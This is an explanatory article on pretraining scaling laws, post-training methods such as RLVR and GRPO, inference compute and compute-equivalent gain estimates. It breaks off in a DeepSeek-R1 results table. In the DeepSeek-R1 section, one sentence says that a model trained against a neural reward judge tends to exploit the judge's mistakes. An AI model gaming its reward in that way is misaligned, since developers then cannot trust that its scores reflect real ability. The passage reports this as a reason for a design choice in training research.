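# Capability gains from post-training and inference compute, and whether pretraining scaling laws miss them

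## Pretraining scaling laws and what happens to a model afterwards

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the network learns to make these predictions from a huge body of writing and code. This produces the base model. Post-training is all the training that follows. Each task the model then performs takes further computation, which researchers call inference compute or test-time compute.

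A pretraining scaling law is an equation that relates the computation used for pretraining to how well the base model predicts text. Developers have used these laws to plan large training runs since 2020, and the laws are a large part of why people treat training compute as a measure of AI progress. But what a model can do also depends on its later training, the software around it and how long it works on a problem, and the equations don't include these factors.

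### Tokens, parameters, FLOP and loss

Models process text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words and sometimes fragments. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web dataset of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the network that training changes a little at a time.

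At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many positions and measured in nats. Lower probabilities give a higher loss. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every actual next token a probability of 1. A loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in seven, since e^1.94 is close to 7.

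Compute comes in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives the bill for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running the network forward over one token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much, and the two together give the factor of six. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with an itemised count for six models, and the two agreed to within 10%. A trained model needs only the forward pass to answer a question, so generating text takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

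### The loss law, 2020 to 2022

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Their exponent for compute was 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) the compute. Their formula has no floor, so all of the loss counts as reducible.

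Large networks learn more from each token than small ones do, so the scaling laws also implied that most of any extra compute should go into model size. With a tenfold budget, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice two years later. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with a formula that remains the standard one:

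L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of the trained model. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens, D. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

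Because α and β are close, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for reducing the size of training steps) for every run, whatever its length. This made short runs perform worse than they could have, so data looked less valuable.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The paper's loss formula gives about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better on nearly every test.

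These constants also imply a steeper compute curve than Kaplan's. If the developer splits the compute budget optimally, the reducible part of the loss falls with an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes roughly 30% of it. But at Chinchilla's scale the reducible part is only about 0.25 of the total 1.94 nats, so the total loss falls by only about 4%. The exact values deserve little weight, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and disputed the confidence intervals around this fit. Both laws share the same general shape, in which loss falls smoothly but each further reduction takes much more compute.

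Developers still use the formula, but many no longer follow its advice on how to split compute between model size and training data. They train smaller models on more data than it recommends, because smaller models take less compute to run. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, about 170 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues formally that when the budget includes the compute for drawing several answers per question, the best choice shifts towards smaller models and more data.

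### A law about loss is not a law about abilities

A language model's loss is only loosely connected to the abilities people want from it. Loss is an average over every token in a sample of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether the model can prove a theorem or repair a program. Chinchilla's predicted loss was about 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Yet Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

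Benchmark scores also change with compute differently from loss. A score cannot exceed 100%, and on a four-option test it starts at 25%, the score expected from guessing. Between these limits, it often follows an S-curve against the logarithm of compute that is flat, then steep, then flat again. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) models the score as staying at a floor until an "emergence point" and then rising. The initial flat stretch makes forecasting hard because small models that all score at chance give almost no information about where the rise will start.

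The usual workaround, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes, is to predict loss from compute with one curve, then convert that loss into a score on a particular benchmark with another. The second step is the less reliable one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, or fell as loss improved. Small changes in set-up also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one research group's models improved steadily while another's rose and fell. The two groups had used different architectures, task formats and numbers of answer options.

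The 39% figure is strict because it counts sudden jumps as failures, even where an S-curve might describe them well. Loss does track capability under some conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews work in which the two stayed closely related across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer, provided that the pretraining data stayed the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly treats scaling laws in general as local empirical fits that stay useful while the data, training method and test stay comparable.

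How the models are prompted and tested is one of those conditions. A curve fitted to base models that answer in a single short reply applies only to models used that way. If the same models can reason at length or use a calculator, their scores change while their pretraining compute stays the same.

### From base model to working system

Olmo 3 is useful for studying the later stages because its developers released the data, code and checkpoints for all of them. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the base model is trained in three steps: the main pretraining run, a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and a phase on long documents. All three change the weights. Midtraining partly overlaps with post-training, since the Olmo team included instructions and samples of step-by-step reasoning in it. *Priming Base Models for Agentic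 Post-Training* (2026) goes further and uses midtraining to train on records of models working with tools.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it to predict the next token on prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to answer a question, whereas a base model may follow it with more questions, as a web page might. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, the sample responses include a long chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer.

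Preference training comes next and also changes the weights. Its training data are pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict which response people would prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used for Olmo 3, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate scoring model.

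The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which also changes the weights. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. No one has to write an example solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, describes fine-tuning as teaching form, preference training as teaching taste, and RLVR as teaching judgment. Models that have learned through reinforcement learning to use long chains of thought are called reasoning models.

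In deployment the weights stay fixed, but prompts and scaffolds change the model's input. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. A coding scaffold, for instance, lets the model open files, run tests, read error messages and try again, and each result becomes new input. Repeated attempts also increase the computation per task. The token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may read and write on one task, limits that computation.

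None of this enters N or D, but until recently the omitted compute was small. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* cites an estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. The share has since grown. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts reinforcement learning at 17% of the total for one full pipeline, excluding the generation of training data, and expects it to rise. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training.

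The effect on scores can be out of all proportion to that cost. Ettinger and colleagues compare the improved 3.1 release of Olmo 3 Think with the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, a predecessor with the same number of parameters:

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.6% | 80.6% |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 10.6% | 83.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 77.1% | 86.4% |
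| PopQA (recall of facts) | 37.2% | 30.9% |

The comparison is confounded because the pretraining data and midtraining changed between the two generations, and the newer model writes far more before it answers. Still, a forecast from parameter count alone would have predicted the same performance for both models. They are fairly close on factual recall, but the older model can barely do mathematics.

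What a score means also depends on how many tries the model gets. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves with a single answer. With pass@k, the model gives k answers to each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. The choice of k changes the scaling law. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits pass@k to pretraining compute with an equation in which every constant, including the floor and the exponent, must vary with k.

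### What pretraining compute still predicts

Pretraining compute still matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from thousands of post-trained models to estimate how well the best ones perform at each level of pretraining compute. It sets this limit at the 98th percentile, so that outliers don't determine it, and finds that the limit follows an S-curve as compute increases. At 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute the 6ND rule gives for training Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens, the limit is 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The limit also rises with compute more consistently than the scores of base models, among which a larger training run quite often goes with a lower score.

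How far the base models fall below that line depends on the task. They are already close to it on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that leans on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. The line can also move over time. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models still marked the limit for the next period's, but in mathematics newer models kept exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for models of 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on hard MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold model size constant but not compute, so longer pretraining may explain some of the increase.

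The benefits of better pretraining also seem to last through later training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss predicted those scores more closely than it predicted scores just before reinforcement learning.

Researchers have tried to extend scaling analysis to the gains made after pretraining. Some convert these gains into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to achieve the same improvement. Others fit a separate S-curve to the gains from reinforcement learning, as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does. Researchers disagree about how large the gains are, where they come from and how long they can continue, and so about what a forecast based on pretraining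 compute leaves out.

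## The view that cheap improvements after pretraining make compute-based forecasts too low

In 2023, most ways of improving a finished language model used almost no compute compared with the training run that produced it. Asking for worked steps in the prompt takes no training. Teaching a model to use a calculator or a web browser took about a thousandth of the original compute, or less. If changes like these raise performance as much as a several times larger training run would, anyone who estimates a model's abilities from its pretraining compute will guess too low.

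Davidson, Denain and colleagues quantified this argument in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) by analysing fourteen such improvements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it part of a much wider forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

### The unhobbling argument

Aschenbrenner divides the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 into three parts. The first is compute, since OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-2. The second is better pretraining methods, which made that compute perhaps another 10 to 100 times more effective. He calls the third "unhobbling". He argues that a base model has learned far more than it shows when simply asked a question, and that fairly simple changes let it use the rest. He compares theMODEL without these changes to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics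 problem with the first thing that comes to mind.

The changes *Situational Awareness* lists include RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting, tools, scaffolds and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Its best evidence compares versions of GPT-4 that share a base model and therefore the same pretraining compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested them on tasks that require a model to act over many steps. *Situational Awareness* reports that the base model completed 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI first released completed 20%. By mid-2024, better post-training, tools and scaffolding had raised the figure to nearly 40%.

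Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from longer thinking. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, and a model that could make good use of millions of tokens would have the equivalent of months. To guess the size of the gain, he used a result from the board game Hex, in which about 16 times the thinking compute can replace 10 times the training compute. If language models followed a similar rule, 10,000 times as much thinking would match roughly 1,000 times as much pretraining.

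Results from a board game are weak evidence for that exchange rate. But he also guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its own errors, and about three months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. A forecaster relying on the pretraining scaling laws alone would have had no reason to expect it.

### How each improvement works

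Here is an invented problem. A bakery sells 37 trays of 24 rolls each, at 45 cents a roll. How much money does it take in? The answer is $399.60.

A model that has to answer immediately must do all the arithmetic in the forward pass that produces the first digit, and a forward pass contains a fixed amount of computation. Chain-of-thought prompting avoids this limit by getting the model to write out intermediate steps. The prompt includes a few problems with worked solutions, and the model imitates them, writing first that 37 × 24 = 888 and then that 888 × 0.45 = 399.60. Each result becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can do the steps one after another. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes the written steps and the model's internal state as complementary parts of one process. However, if the model writes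 878 for the first product, it will probably carry the error through to the final answer.

The extra text means an answer can take up to ten times as much compute to produce. Some of the benefit may be available with less. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) tested prompts that ask the model to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems like the bakery one, models averaged 21.8% with this kind of prompt and 20.2% with a prompt that asked for a summary afterwards. The proposed explanation is that a model already computes some of what it will need for later text while writing the answer. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra compute.

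Tools do part of the work outside the network. The model writes a request in a set format, such as a request for a calculator to multiply 37 by 24. The surrounding software pauses the generation, runs the calculator, inserts 888 and lets the model continue. A search engine can supply facts that the model never memorised in the same way. Developers can teach the format by fine-tuning on text that contains such requests, or describe the tools in the prompt if the model follows instructions well enough.

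A scaffold controls a series of calls to the model. For the bakery problem, it might use one call to plan the calculation, another to carry it out and another to check the result, and start again if the check fails. More elaborate scaffolds search through possible solutions. In Tree of Thoughts, the model generates several possible next steps and rates each one, and an ordinary search algorithm chooses which to pursue. This helps with puzzles where a promising start often doesn't lead to a solution, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes over 100 times the compute of a single chain of thought. In Reflexion, the model writes a comment on why its last attempt failed, and the scaffold adds the comment to the prompt for the next one.

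Developers can also have a model generate many answers and choose among them. Language models pick each token with some randomness, so a hundred attempts at the bakery problem will differ. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. This works when correct solutions reach the same number and wrong ones reach many different numbers, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. Another way to choose is to use a verifier, a second model that estimates how likely each solution is to be right. To build one for GSM8K, researchers had a model attempt 7,500 training problems 100 times each, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which attempts were correct.

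Fine-tuning on generated data differs from the other methods because it changes the weights. The model writes solutions, some test removes the bad ones, and training on the remainder makes similar solutions more likely. In one case that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the model trained on those that worked. The test matters a great deal. When a small model trained on a larger model's solutions, its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% without the interpreter's check and to 38.2% with it. (RLVR also relies on automatic checking, but the model keeps producing new attempts as it learns.)

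Some of the gain from such training can come from something other than better problem-solving. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) fine-tuned models on records of debates between copies of themselves. Before training, one small model reached the token limit without finishing on 82.8% of MATH problems, so learning to finish in time would raise its score even if its mathematics did not improve. The study separated the two effects and attributed 69% to 100% of the gains to better reasoning.

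### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point rise on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point rise on a test of recall, so Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute. Suppose a model is trained with compute C and then given some improvement. If an unimproved model of the same kind would have needed training compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

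The difficulty lies in finding C′, since nobody is going to train the larger model to find out. One solution is to fit an S-curve to the scores of several unimproved models from one family:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

The floor is the score from guessing, the ceiling is the highest possible score, m is the logarithm of the compute at which the curve is halfway up, and k sets its steepness. The following figures are invented. On a four-option test with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, m = 25 and k = 1, the curve gives these scores:

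| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Score without the improvement (invented) |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | 34% |
| 10^24 | 45% |
| 10^25 | 63% |
| 10^26 | 80% |
| 10^27 | 91% |

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 63% when it answers at once and 80% when it reasons first. The curve reaches 80% at 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by 10^25 gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

In the same example, a small change in the improved score can change the calculated gain a lot. If the improved score were 83%, the gain would be 17. The calculation is much more sensitive near the top of the curve, where an improved score of 91% gives a gain of about 100 and 94% gives about 280. Three points is a normal amount of noise on a test with a few hundred questions, so large gains calculated from high scores are very unreliable.

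Davidson and colleagues rarely had enough data for a curve, since they ran no experiments and worked from published results. They usually looked for a small model with the improvement that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. In other cases they drew a straight line between a few points. For example, about 200 times the compute had raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 20 points. Verifiers trained on human ratings of each step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

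Using straight lines can also produce absurd results. For Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific papers, this method gives a gain of 1,700 on the MATH benchmark, and 1.2 million when Minerva also uses majority voting. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these estimates are implausibly high.

### What the 2023 survey found

Most of the improvements in the survey were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some were worth more than 20 times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and helped to produce the survey, summarised the results as gains of 5 to 20 times at less than 1% of the cost. GSM8K is the test on which the most methods can be compared:

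| Improvement | Basis of the estimate | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | PaLM 62B gained more from the prompt than from growing to 540B | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | GPT-3 6B with a verifier beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 175B | over 26 | about 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on scientific papers (Minerva) | straight-line fit from PaLM 62B | about 5 | unchanged |
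| Minerva with majority voting | straight-line fit from PaLM 62B | about 6 | over 16 times |

The survey has no GSM8K figures for tools or scaffolds, but it has some for other tests. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic, facts and dates. This implies a gain above 20, and the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the pretraining compute. Access to a translator made no significant difference on translation. LATS, a scaffold that combines tree search with feedback from running code, lifted GPT-3.5 above a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming test. That implies a gain above 10, at about 80 times the compute per answer.

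InstructGPT, the model that established RLHF as standard practice, shows how much the choice of test can matter. Its gain was above 3,900 when measured by which responses human judges preferred, but OpenAI had trained it to produce responses that people prefer. The gain was above 130 on three other language benchmarks, and there was no gain on many more.

Davidson and colleagues also supply the best evidence against their own larger estimates. The PaLM models were a poor basis for comparison because all of them were trained on 780 billion tokens. The largest had about 1.4 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest about 20. Growing from 62 to 540 billion parameters therefore improved performance less than that much compute should have, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models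 that were probably better trained. On seven of eight datasets, chain of thought improved performance only as much as using 1.2 to 2 times the compute would have. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model scored below the smaller one without chain of thought, so the calculation produced a meaningless figure, although chain of thought raised the larger model's score by over ten points.

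Those datasets were mostly less mathematical than GSM8K, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, "5 to 20 times" better describes what a good technique could do on a test that suited it than a typical effect on a model's abilities overall. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their methods do well. When a benchmark offered several pairs of models to compare, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the pair with the highest gain. This is reasonable if each gain is a lower bound and is measured cleanly, but it biases the estimate upwards if the measurements are noisy.

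### Reasoning models

Reasoning models arrived after the survey and strengthened the case for this view, because one method improved performance across a wide range of tests. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted S-curves to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and compared GPT-4o with o1, which they took to be its reasoning counterpart. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

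Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. They thought it plausible that, at least on these benchmarks, reasoning models were a bigger step than the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They also thought the reasoning models had taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

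Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without "extended thinking", so the gain can be divided between training and longer thinking. The two parts were about equal. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means roughly 3 times from training and another 3 times from thinking. But even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

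Reasoning produced essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch had data for, and an improvement of more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Scores barely improved on a test of working out where a photograph was taken and on a test of creative fiction. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check, because developers can train most effectively on those tasks. They also point out that benchmarks in general favour such tasks, which may make the improvement look broader than it is in ordinary use.

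All these figures depend on guesses about unpublished facts. OpenAI has not said which base model o1 or o3 was built on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. The curve also probably makes the estimate too low, because it attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, when they also had better pretraining methods. This overstates the gain from extra compute, and so understates how much extra compute would match the gain from reasoning.

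### Where the measure breaks down

The survey and the Epoch estimate both show that the multiplier needed to correct a compute-based forecast varies by task, and the same is true for newer models. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that sorts its problems by the kind of thinking they need, measured how much current models gain from each increase in their thinking budget. Moving from medium to high effort raised ability by 0.26 units on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning, but only by about half as much on world knowledge, where a longer chain of thought can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

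The multiplier also changes with the size of the model. Few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved examples, helped the smallest versions of GPT-3 little and the largest a lot. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found a similar pattern for reinforcement learning in chess models of up to a billion parameters. The more games a model was pretrained on, the more its puzzle score rose with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The same happened with a language model trained on mathematics.

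*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a decade's worth of improvements to pretraining methods in small training runs of around 10^15 FLOP and found a combined gain of about 8 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the whole field. Most of the difference comes from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. If post-training works the same way, the gain measured on one generation of models will be too low for the next. That would support the view's general claim but make any particular multiplier less useful.

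Multiplying the gains together would also be unreliable. For chain of thought, a verifier and Minerva's fine-tuning on GSM8K, it would suggest a combined gain equivalent to over 1,000 times the training compute, but those gains have different starting points, and the methods partly fix the same errors. Adding majority voting to Minerva raised its gain on GSM8K only from about 5 times to about 6 times. AlphaCode, DeepMind's competitive programming system, provides a rare record of improvements added one at a time. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, the score of its one-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7% to 12.2% after six additions. Two changes to the fine-tuning produced most of the rise, and three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several methods target one task, but they found few studies that measured the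 methods both separately and together.

A compute-equivalent gain also combines one-time and recurring costs in a single measure. A developer pays for pretraining once, but someone pays for a chain of thought or a hundred sampled answers every time the model gets a question. For a single important problem, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, a 200-fold increase in the cost of an answer is trivial compared with the cost of a training run. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the same increase may be unaffordable. So these improvements are most affordable when someone wants to know the most a model can do, which is also when an underestimate would be most dangerous.

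Large gains can also be equivalent to training runs that nobody could carry out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, and one of 10^28 FLOP needs about 180 trillion. Aschenbrenner estimates that the web crawl most developers use contains about 30 trillion tokens after simple deduplication. Developers can repeat data a few times or generate more, but then the old scaling curve may no longer apply. Ho and Berg concede that for very large gains, the equivalent pretraining run could be purely fictional.

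*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, takes this objection further. It puts RLHF, RLVR, long reasoning and tools in a separate category of changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. Davidson and colleagues accept this for many agents. A bare language model can't run a program and read the error message, however much pretraining it has had, so there is no larger model to compare the improved one with. This is a problem for the unit of measurement, but it doesn't refute the view, because if some abilities have no equivalent in pretraining compute, a forecast based on that compute misses them completely.

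Many forecasts use the scores of released models, which already include the prompting and post-training of their time, so the view's assumption that forecasters leave these improvements out is less well supported. Such a forecast is too low only if the improvements continue. In Zhang and colleagues' data, they continued most clearly in mathematics.

### Costs and estimates since 2025

The part of the argument that has held up worst is the claim that these improvements take little compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. That is well above the share estimated for the related model R1-Zero, and both are far above the "less than 1%" of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most language models had until recently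 been trained with about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Epoch believes that OpenAI then moved compute into post-training because it brought better returns, and that GPT-5 therefore took less training compute overall than GPT-4.5.

There is no good recent figure for how much these improvements add. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has entries up to September 2026, but its latest estimate for reasoning models is from August 2025. The closest substitutes measure all software progress together, by how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that it falls around 10 times a year with post-training included, and gave an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence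 Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a best guess of about 20 times a year, despite its title, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Neither estimate isolates the improvements made after pretraining. Ho thought there was too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. The only annual figure he found for post-training alone, a factor of 3, is from Anthropic's safety policy, which calls it an informal estimate and doesn't explain where it came from.

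## The view that reinforcement learning has its own scaling law

Davidson and colleagues could estimate how much an improvement made after pretraining helped, but they could not predict the next one. Reinforcement learning (RL) may be more predictable, because a developer can keep adding compute to it. A developer can train a model on checkable problems for an hour or for months, and its score keeps rising for much of that time. If the rise follows a regular curve, RL compute has its own scaling law, and forecasts based only on pretraining compute omit a measurable source of progress.

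Developers have been spending as though reinforcement learning (RL) has its own scaling law. OpenAI published a chart of o1's accuracy rising with RL compute, and according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, OpenAI then used more than ten times as much for o3. xAI made a similar increase in RL compute between Grok 3 and Grok 4. But OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1, so the public evidence for a law comes from other groups.

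### How a model learns from its own attempts

Most developers who publish their methods do RLVR, the training on automatically checked problems, with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The bakery problem from the previous section, whose answer is $399.60, can illustrate one round of this training.

First, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Say it writes eight, and two of them end in $399.60. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The eight rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO then scores each answer against its group, using a number that researchers call the advantage:

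advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the two correct answers become more likely and those in the six wrong answers become less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger adjustment. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so unnecessary steps in a correct answer are reinforced too. This evens out only over many problems, because steps that help appear more often in correct answers.

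Two limits keep a single round from changing the model too much. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set amount, often 20%, since the model wrote it, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. A penalty also grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The model then writes answers to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

Because GRPO compares answers within a group, a rare success counts for more than a common one. A correct answer would get an advantage of 2.65 if it were the only one of the eight, but 0.38 if seven were correct. If all eight were correct or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, or large groups. When a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight has an 8% chance of including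 a success, and a group of 128 has a 72% chance.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect partway through an answer. That network is usually about as large as the model, and expected reward is hard to estimate when the only reward comes at the end of a long chain of thought. GRPO replaces the second network with the group's average reward.

### DeepSeek-R1

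The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of this kind of training at scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. To make the first model, R1-Zero, it applied RL to the base model without supervised fine-tuning first, because it thought human examples might restrict how the model learned to reason.

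The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Programs checked the mathematics, and a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because, over a long run, the model being trained tends to exploit the network's mistakes. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

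R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favour length. It began to recheck its work and try other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly at one point. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, both the score and the length of the answers jumped. The rise in pass@1 therefore includes the effect of using more inference compute per problem, and the published figures do not separate that effect from the rest of the gain.

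R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek began again from the same base model and alternated fine-tuning with RL. Its scores at each stage show what each kind of training did:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
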